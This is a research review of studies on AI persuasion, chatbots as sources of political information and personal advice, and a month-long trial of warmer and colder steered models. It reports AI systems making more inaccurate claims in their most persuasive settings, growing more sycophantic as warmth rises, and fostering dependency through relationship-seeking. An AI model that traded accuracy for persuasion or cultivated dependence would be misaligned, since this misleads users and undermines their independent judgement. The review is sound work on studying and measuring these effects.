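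The claim holds for the largest gains in the study but not for every gain. Reward modelling added only 0.6 points to commercial models, less than the predicted benefit of ten times more computation. The evidence for post-training in leading commercial models therefore depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI could see what the company had changed between them. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. If so, a company could increase its product's influence over users by accident while improving something else.

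To compare styles of argument, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that other people agreed, or ask about the person's views before arguing. The prompt to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appealing to moral values and asking about the person's views first both did worse than the basic prompt.

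Using participants' personal data made the models more persuasive by only 0.4 points on average, much less than many people had feared. Some models received the participant's starting score and written reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and party. The researchers used this information in prompts, in training and in choosing replies, and none of these methods added more than 1 point.

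The study is good evidence that a short profile of a voter does not make AI especially persuasive to them. It does not show how persuasive a system could be after months of private conversation with the same user, since the model had no history with any of the participants.

### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

The number of factual claims may explain why an instruction to use facts worked so well. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims across the conversations and found that versions of the AI that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Comparing the eight prompts, they estimated that each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the versions tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

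More claims often meant more false ones. The researchers had an AI model with web access score every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. To check the scoring, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims met that threshold.

The more persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. With the prompt that asked for evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Reward modelling reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Training models to imitate good conversations made them nearly 5 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive.

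Across the whole study, false claims added nothing to the models' persuasiveness once the researchers had controlled for the total number of claims. When they told one large Llama model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that false claims may appear because a model told to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts adding weaker material.

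Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, training and use of personal data. Such a system would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims in a conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Campaigners who wanted only to persuade would thus have a reason to accept more errors, even if they did not intend to deceive.

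### Debate champions and professional canvassers

A shift of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same time. AISI and Oxford researchers addressed this question in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers published their planned analyses before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

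The measurements were much the same as before. People rated one of ten British policies, and a website then randomly matched them with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted with AI about something non-political. Participants did not learn whether their persuader was human or AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all used the evidence-heavy style that had worked best in the Science study.

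The researchers tried hard to find people who could out-persuade the AI. Before the first experiment, they held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. For comparison, they tested ordinary members of the public. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies, were paid for an average of eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. Later, the researchers brought in canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held about 10,000 conversations or more in their careers.

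| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Of the people who started out against a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. When the researchers estimated an effect for each debater and member of the public separately, none was above the AI average.

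For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after.

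Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made some AI models write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before replying, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell more than their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

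So the models won by supplying more material in the time available, not through greater rhetorical skill. The rules of the experiment may also have held the humans back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people using AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. People also speak much faster than they type, so the gap might be smaller on the telephone or the doorstep, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave open. The result is still relevant to politics, because a good deal of campaigning already happens by text message and campaigns will not have to slow their chatbots down.

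In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6p over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, which explained what small donations could achieve, increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The result shows that persuasion can change what people do as well as the views they report on a slider. It is weaker evidence about large gifts or votes, because most people risk little when they give away part of an unexpected pound.

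In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. About two-thirds of those from the first three experiments rated the policies once more, mostly ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect. For people who use a chatbot every day, that question matters more than how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

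### Paid participants and real voters

The main doubt about all these experiments is that the participants had agreed to take part. People paid for a study have set aside time and expect to read, whereas a voter can delete a campaign message, close the window or walk away from the door.

Hackenburg and colleagues first address the objection that Prolific users are unusual. When they weighted the participants to match the British population by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. They also cite earlier research in which experiments on paid online participants and on representative samples gave similar patterns of results. This is a fair answer, but even a representative sample would include only people who had agreed to read an argument.

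Participants in the Science study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was already more persuasive than humans in participants' first session. They also argue that an effect still detectable months later is hard to explain as careless answering or a wish to please the researchers. This evidence makes it likely that participants really changed their minds. It does not show how many voters would choose to start such a conversation, and neither paper claims that it does. The Science paper calls voluntary attention a "critical bottleneck" for real-world persuasion.

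The effect on an electorate depends on how many voters have such conversations. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved their opinion by 9.4 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by less than a tenth of a point, and most of that shift would fade within a month. A shift that small could still matter in a very close vote, particularly if a campaign could reach the right voters.

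Other studies only partly settle the matter. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants.

Each participant chatted for roughly six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This extends the finding to another country and to candidates, but Hause Lin worked on both this study and the one in Science, so they are not fully independent. Petrova (2025) reported in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. But people must agree to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, whereas an advertisement reaches millions who never asked to see it.

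Chen, Kalla and others, who were not involved in the AISI experiments, examined the risk to democracies in a 2025 preprint. Both AISI papers cite their work as a reason for caution, and the Science paper cites it to support the point that the conditions that make AI most persuasive may be the hardest to achieve outside a study.

General-purpose chatbots avoid this bottleneck because hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. AISI has studied separately how voters use chatbots for information. A company that changed how its chatbot discussed a policy would have a larger audience than any campaign could assemble, although users who ask a question may be less willing to read a long political argument than people in an experiment.

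In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion with AI systems. In their revised 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public. Those reports contain little evidence of how many people the conversations persuaded.

### Persuasion, manipulation and independent judgement

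In rational persuasion, one side offers reasons that the other is able to examine and reject, so a person who changes her mind keeps her agency. For example, a resident who opposes a new bypass might read the traffic figures, find them sound and decide to support it. She has used her own judgement, and would have reason to change back if the figures later proved wrong. Manipulation damages a person's agency, even when the conclusion is right, because it gets around this ability through means such as lying, playing on an unrelated fear, or hiding who is speaking and why.

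Much of the persuasion in the experiments looks rational. Evidence worked better than stories or moral appeals, personal data added little, and instructing the AI to invent facts did not help. Compared with people who talked to the slower version, people who talked to the unrestricted AI felt that they had heard stronger arguments and learned more.

But people were poor judges of how well informed they were. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds, which was too fast for any reader to check them.

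Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, and these differ in what they imply for agency. A person who encounters more claims may be more likely to find the one argument that bears on her concerns, which would be a respectable reason to change her mind. Alternatively, she may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing any of them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and both could be true of different people or even of the same conversation.

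The choice of policies raises a further difficulty. For many topics in the Science study, the researchers included both left-leaning and right-leaning positions and randomly chose which one each participant heard defended. On average, people moved towards the position the AI was instructed to support, so they cannot all have been moving towards the better answer. Each might still have responded sensibly to the evidence they were given, as a juror might after hearing only the prosecution.

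The difference between one person's judgement and a whole public's matters here. Researchers chose which position the AI argued for in the experiments, but in ordinary use that choice would belong to whoever paid for the system or built it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute relied on the same few AI companies, those companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models would argue for. Influence could also become less concentrated, since a small charity could now afford advocacy that only rich organisations used to buy. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about culture is closer to the first possibility. They worry that citizens would still form opinions and vote on them, but that those opinions would increasingly follow the interests of whoever controls the AI systems.

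A randomised trial can show that a conversation changed someone's answer, and by how much. To find out whether that person was still exercising their own judgement, researchers would need to run further tests, such as having a second AI argue the other side, telling people beforehand that the model had been instructed to persuade them, or telling them later which claims were false. The Science study already asked participants to explain in their own words why their views had changed, which researchers could build on. If the participant who went from 40 to 51 learned that the claims she found most convincing were untrue and went back to 40, her opinion would still depend on reasons. There would be more cause for concern if she stayed at 51 and could no longer say why.

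## Using chatbots for political information and personal advice

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to argue for. People more often ask chatbots their own questions, about an election, a job or a quarrel at home. AISI published two studies of such questions in autumn 2025, one on political information and one on personal advice.

### How many voters asked a chatbot

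For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of 4 July 2024. About 1,000 of them used chatbots, and 32% of those users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked one about current affairs or politics.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, posted on 30 September 2025, these people were looking for information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". But the researchers asked about any "UK current affairs or political issues", with the election as one example, and about the previous four weeks, although AISI has described the figure as covering the week before the election. Someone who had asked ChatGPT in mid-June why mortgage rates were high would therefore count.

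Only 9% of respondents said they had used AI chatbots to find out about politics, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 29% for internet search. Chatbots therefore played a small part in the 2024 campaign, though the survey can't show how many people used one to choose a party.

Of people who had used a chatbot for politics, 89% found it useful, 87% thought it accurate and 62% considered it politically neutral. Four in ten said it had affected how likely they were to vote, usually by making them more likely to.

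A survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen has since found that more people are getting political information from AI, according to LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026). For *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (2026), Luxton, Frelin and colleagues surveyed Scottish voters in the week before that year's parliamentary election. They found that 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, but 7% had used one to help decide who to vote for, rising to 13% among those aged 16 to 24.

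Luxton and colleagues found that only 13% of their Scottish respondents thought AI's political information was very or completely accurate. This isn't comparable with AISI's 87%, because they asked all respondents, while AISI's figure covers only people who had used a chatbot for politics. The age groups that used AI most were also the most likely to think it biased, so people do not necessarily trust the sources they use.

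### Chatbots against internet search

Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised controlled trials with 2,858 people to find out whether chatbots misinform their users. In the first, 1,147 participants rated 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each person then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned each person's two topics and whether they would use a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral). The other two topics served as a comparison.

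People learned a little from both chatbots and search. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search users, the rise was 0.08 and the fall 0.10. The researchers found no reliable difference in learning between the groups. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

AISI has called the two effects "virtually identical", which is slightly stronger than the data support. The researchers' statistical model put the average gain from either kind of research at 0.26, and their best estimate of the difference between the methods was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. They had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible. The range extends beyond that in both directions, so one method could have taught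 people noticeably more than the other without the trial detecting it.

People who researched a topic with a chatbot moved somewhat towards progressive views on it, but people who used search moved about as far. Without the search group for comparison, the chatbot users' shift might have been mistaken for political bias in the AI.

In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a reliable difference compared with the ordinary chatbot. This does not contradict the persuasion experiments, because the designs differed. The control group in those experiments did not discuss politics, whereas everyone in these trials researched it. These trials also mainly measured belief in factual statements, and their persuasive chatbot argued for the user's existing opinion about half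 the time.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied four issues in one country, in short sessions, and did not include models known for a strong political slant. They also did not test newer chatbots that can search the web.

The comparison with search is also quickly becoming outdated. AISI was worried because a chatbot gives a single fluent answer where a search engine gives a list of sources, but search engines now often give a single answer as well. In 2025, 64% of people in the UK had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Across all the countries surveyed, only a third of those who saw such answers said they always or often clicked the links.

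In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI qualifies its result by calling the effect of AI on belief in misinformation an open research question and noting that "other studies found otherwise".

Studies on this subject can disagree partly because they measure different things. Researchers who count errors in a chatbot's answers may find many, as AISI did in its persuasion experiments. Users can still end up better informed on average if most of what they read is right. But the 16 statements used in the trials cover very little of what a person might come to believe, so the trials would have missed false beliefs that participants picked up about other things.

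AISI concluded that widespread fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". This conclusion is fair for average knowledge and the chatbots it tested.

### Twenty minutes of personal advice

In the voter survey, 18% of chatbot users had also asked about personal issues such as health or relationships, and 11% had asked for legal or financial advice. AISI's other study looked at what people do with personal advice.

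In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. Most then discussed that topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They could raise real problems, but because the researchers had recruited and paid them to do so, the study can't show who would ask AI for advice unprompted.

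The researchers randomly assigned about one participant in nine to a control group, which talked to the chatbot about hobbies or interests instead. For everyone else, they varied whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it could see the person's details and questionnaire answers.

About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Discussing a personal problem rather than a hobby therefore raised the share by about 16 percentage points. It seems that most people will report following a chatbot's advice even when it is about a hobby.

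Personal information was the only variation that clearly affected how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues note that the effect could be larger with commercial chatbots, which may retain information from dozens or hundreds of conversations.

Luettgau and colleagues were particularly concerned that people did not seem to become more cautious as the stakes rose. They used an AI model to rate how consequential and how reversible the main advice in each conversation was, and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no clear difference from low-stakes advice. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% did what the chatbot suggested.

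That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Advice to leave a violent partner would count as high-stakes, yet ignoring it could be more dangerous than following it. The researchers also found no sign that harmful advice was more common when the stakes were high, so people had no obvious reason to think the chatbot was less reliable in those cases, although a mistake would have done them more harm. Most of the problems were relatively minor, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to serious ones.

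The advice did little for people's wellbeing, which the researchers measured by combining ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers also found no difference between the groups in how many people developed signs of depression or anxiety.

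People who followed the advice reported better wellbeing than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later.

All the figures for following advice are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. The study also had no comparison group that took a problem to a friend or a doctor, or spent 20 minutes thinking about it alone. It therefore can't show whether people follow advice from AI more readily than advice from other people, or how many would have done the same thing without advice.

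### How people can be well informed and still hand over a decision

One study suggests that chatbots leave people no worse informed, and the other suggests that people readily act on what chatbots recommend. These findings are compatible because people can let chatbots make more of their decisions without becoming less informed.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. She asks a chatbot about redundancy rights and typical salaries, and it answers correctly. She then asks what she should do, it recommends staying, and she stays. She would now score higher on a test of knowledge. But she may have let the chatbot weigh security against ambition, which was the central part of the decision.

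Accurate information could even encourage people to rely on chatbots for more than facts. Someone whose factual questions have been answered correctly may go on to ask about values, even when the question has no correct answer. AISI has not tested whether this happens. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, covering a 2026 UK survey, reported that the most common reason for using AI was to check facts found elsewhere, but that about 4.5% had directly asked a chatbot whom to vote for.

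Gradual disempowerment in personal decisions might involve people handing over their judgement to AI because it usually serves them well. In that case, checking the accuracy of its answers would reveal nothing wrong.

The number of separate advisers matters too. When a million people consult their friends, they get varied opinions. If they all consult the same two or three chatbots, a slight tendency in one model to recommend caution could shift many careers and marriages in the same direction, even if each person had good reason to take the advice. AISI looked at one model and at each participant separately, so its study could not detect such an effect.

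The share of people who follow a chatbot's advice doesn't show whether they have lost agency, because it includes both someone who used the chatbot's tips to get a pay rise and someone who no longer makes a decision without asking it.

### Telling sensible trust from overreliance

Following good advice from a doctor or friend isn't usually considered overreliance, and advice from AI may deserve trust as well. In two studies described in the 2025 paper *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice above the most popular advice on the discussion site Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Following the chatbot may be the better choice for someone whose realistic alternative is an internet forum.

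Overreliance means trusting an AI more than its reliability justifies. To detect it, researchers need to know how good the AI's advice is and whether people follow good advice more often than bad.

The share of people who follow a chatbot's advice doesn't show whether they reject bad advice. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns ask a chatbot for advice, and in each town 90 get sound advice and 10 get unsound advice. In the first town, 75 people follow the sound advice and one follows the unsound advice. In the second, 68 follow the sound advice and eight follow the unsound advice. In both towns 76% of people follow the advice, almost exactly the figure in AISI's study, but people reliably reject bad advice only in the first.

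AISI's study could not show whether people would reject seriously bad advice from a chatbot, because participants saw almost none. To protect them, the researchers used another AI model to check every reply and replace any that looked harmful. Even before this filter, only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one.

Researchers can test people's willingness to overrule AI more safely by using harmless mistakes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who had spent five days getting relationship advice from a chatbot. Participants then had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. To encourage care, the researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers.

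Participants whose chatbot used personal information accepted no more impossible suggestions than those whose chatbot had no information about them. But every participant had used a chatbot, and the researchers ran the test only once, so the result does not show whether regular use weakens people's judgement. Rejecting an impossible use for a household object is also much easier than spotting bad advice about a marriage. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others that is closer to real advice. Few people in that experiment adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system gave poor reasons.

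Repeated use matters because dependence normally develops over time. Participants in the Google DeepMind study became more willing to take the chatbot's advice during the five days, whether or not the chatbot used personal information. This would be sensible if they had learned the advice was good, but a warning sign if they became more willing regardless of its quality.

In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. Every group used AI, so the researchers can't be sure that the chatbot caused the decline. If it did, and the effect lasted, people would get fewer second opinions that might help them notice a bad answer.

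Longer use could also affect wellbeing in ways that AISI's single conversation did not. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation with AI every day for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, those asked to use AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives.

Another useful measure is whether people consult anyone else before they act. According to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 18% of people, and 40% of Generation Z, had made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice. Uswitch is a price-comparison company that benefits from publicity, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Researchers could ask the same question in a large trial and record how serious each decision was.

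None of these studies measured loss of skill. To measure it, researchers would have to test people without the chatbot. They could randomly assign some people to use one for personal decisions for six months and others to do without, then ask both groups to work through a new problem unaided, such as comparing two job offers or planning a difficult conversation with a parent. If the chatbot users had become worse at thinking of options or weighing them, they would be dependent on the chatbot even if all the advice they had followed was good. If they did better than the other group, they would have learned something from the chatbot that they could use without it.

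## Emotional support and relationships with AI

People also talk to chatbots for comfort or company rather than for help with a decision. Companies can encourage this by giving a chatbot a personality, a sense of humour and something resembling feelings. AISI first asked whether the British public wanted such systems, then how many people were using AI for support. It also ran a trial of how a month of conversations with a warmer or colder model affects people.

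### What people said they wanted

In March 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,583 UK adults about text chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Should AI systems behave like people?* gives the results for 1,498 of them, weighted to match the population. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so the researchers wrote two opposing versions of each statement and gave each version to half the sample.

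Opinion was firmest on relationships. About 65% opposed people forming relationships with AI even if this might help them, for instance by easing loneliness, while 17% disagreed. Most (61%) also objected to chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, but 52% did not mind a stock phrase like "happy to help". Nearly half (48%) were glad that AI systems were rather stiff and formal, while 22% preferred a more relaxed tone.

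A third of the respondents had never used a chatbot, and the questions were mostly about how chatbots in general should behave. People can disapprove of something in general and still enjoy it themselves. The survey also took place two months before OpenAI demonstrated a voice version of GPT-4o that laughed, teased and told a man he was making it blush.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

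About a year later, AISI asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. It reported that 33% had, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. In its summary, AISI described this as "over a third of UK citizens", which is slightly too high.

These 2,028 people had signed up for AISI's month-long trial. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of those who had used AI in this way had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, while only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have sought this kind of contact.

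The closest comparison is *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. It found that 31% of regular users turned to chatbots for "personal and emotional support" at least occasionally. AISI helped fund the work, but the funders had no role in its design, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

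The AISI and Oxford figures measure different things. AISI's 33% is a share of everyone it asked, whereas Oxford's 31% covers only people who used a chatbot at least once a week. These weekly users made up about 68% of the Oxford sample, so roughly 21% of all Oxford respondents were weekly users who sought support, and less frequent users would add to that. The Oxford question also had no time limit and gave asking for help with important decisions as an example, which some people would call advice. AISI's question included social interaction, which the Oxford researchers asked about separately.

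The two surveys differ much more on companion products. One in five respondents to the Oxford survey said they had used an AI companion at least once, and the question had no time limit. Some may have counted a friendly chat with an ordinary chatbot.

Both research teams recruited through Prolific, the website that supplied participants for the persuasion experiments, and its members seem to use AI more than most people do. In the Oxford sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. The Ipsos survey also found that 35% used one at least weekly. If 31% of those weekly users sought emotional support, they would make up about 11% of adults. AISI matched its sample to the population by age, gender and race, which doesn't correct for an interest in AI. Its respondents had also volunteered to talk to a chatbot for a month. A third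 of UK adults is therefore probably too high an estimate, though even a tenth would be several million people.

### How the researchers made a model warmer or colder

The trial tested relationship-seeking, which Kirk and colleagues defined to include jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of caring about the user. They used a steering vector to vary these behaviours by degrees, as a drug trial varies a dose.

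A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer passes on long lists of numbers, called activations, which hold information about the text, including its meaning and tone. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. The later layers then receive *a* + λ*v*, where *a* is the activations, *v* is the vector and λ is a multiplier the researchers choose to set the strength of the steering. When λ is zero, the model behaves as usual. A positive value pushes it towards the target behaviour, and a negative value pushes it away.

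To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a detached reply to the same message. If a user wrote that she had failed her driving test, for example, the relationship-seeking reply might say the model was sad to hear this after all her practice, while the detached reply might explain how to book another test. The researchers adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made detached replies more likely.

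They applied the vector to Llama 3.1, a freely available 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged that the model became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

Kirk and colleagues steered the model rather than giving it a written instruction to be friendly, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. They simulated users who asked the model, halfway through a conversation, to act like a close friend or more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

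The vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but the warmer models probably still agreed with participants more, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may have come from agreement.

### A month of daily conversations

Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 people in total. In the main one, participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

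Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether each person discussed personal and emotional subjects or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomise which trial people joined, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are less reliable.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones over the month. Every measure runs from 0 to 100.

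| What participants reported | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | 7.4 |
| The model was likeable | 5.4 |
| The model was helpful | 0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Relying on the model | 2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

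Participants found the warm models better company but no more useful. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people noticed it. People had a stronger impression that the warm models remembered past conversations, even when those models had no memory.

### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split.

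Liking changed as expected. In the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had gradually fallen for the warm models and risen for the cold ones.

The researchers measured wanting mainly with one weekly question about how sad people felt that their conversations were finished for the week. Average sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same period, people came to feel less connected to the model and less understood by it, especially if the model was warm.

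The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid daily routine, so it may partly have been a reaction to the trial ending. Since the researchers paid people to turn up, the trial could not show whether anyone would have kept coming back without the money.

To avoid relying on what people said about their feelings, the researchers also told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down. People could leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But people who used warm models were no more likely overall to say goodbye than people who used cold ones. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting and fairly common at the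 coldest. At the coldest setting, 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the model afterwards.

Attachment, engagement, the sense that the model was a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a setting of 0.5. At the warmest setting, people liked the model less and grew less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched their Llama model at a setting of 0.28, so commercial models were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

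Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". The label is stronger than the evidence for it, because the researchers classified people by the direction of change, so even a very small fall in liking counted. The 23% also includes people who spent the month debating policy with a cold model. The comparison between groups is more informative. Warm models produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with cold models, or about 4 percentage points. Warm models combined with emotional conversation produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with cold models combined with political conversation.

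### Mood, loneliness and health

People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, after talking to a warm model than a cold one, though this benefit also shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warm and cold models led to the same emotional health on average, and the plausible range for the difference was narrow enough that a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Social health did not clearly differ either.

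People who discussed their feelings and problems for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than people who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was slightly better off. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a source of harm. That interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, and people weren't randomly assigned between them.

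Neither trial had a group that went without AI, so the trials can show the effect of one kind of model compared with another, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. The French experiment by Fréget and colleagues, in which AI users became lonelier, did make that comparison.

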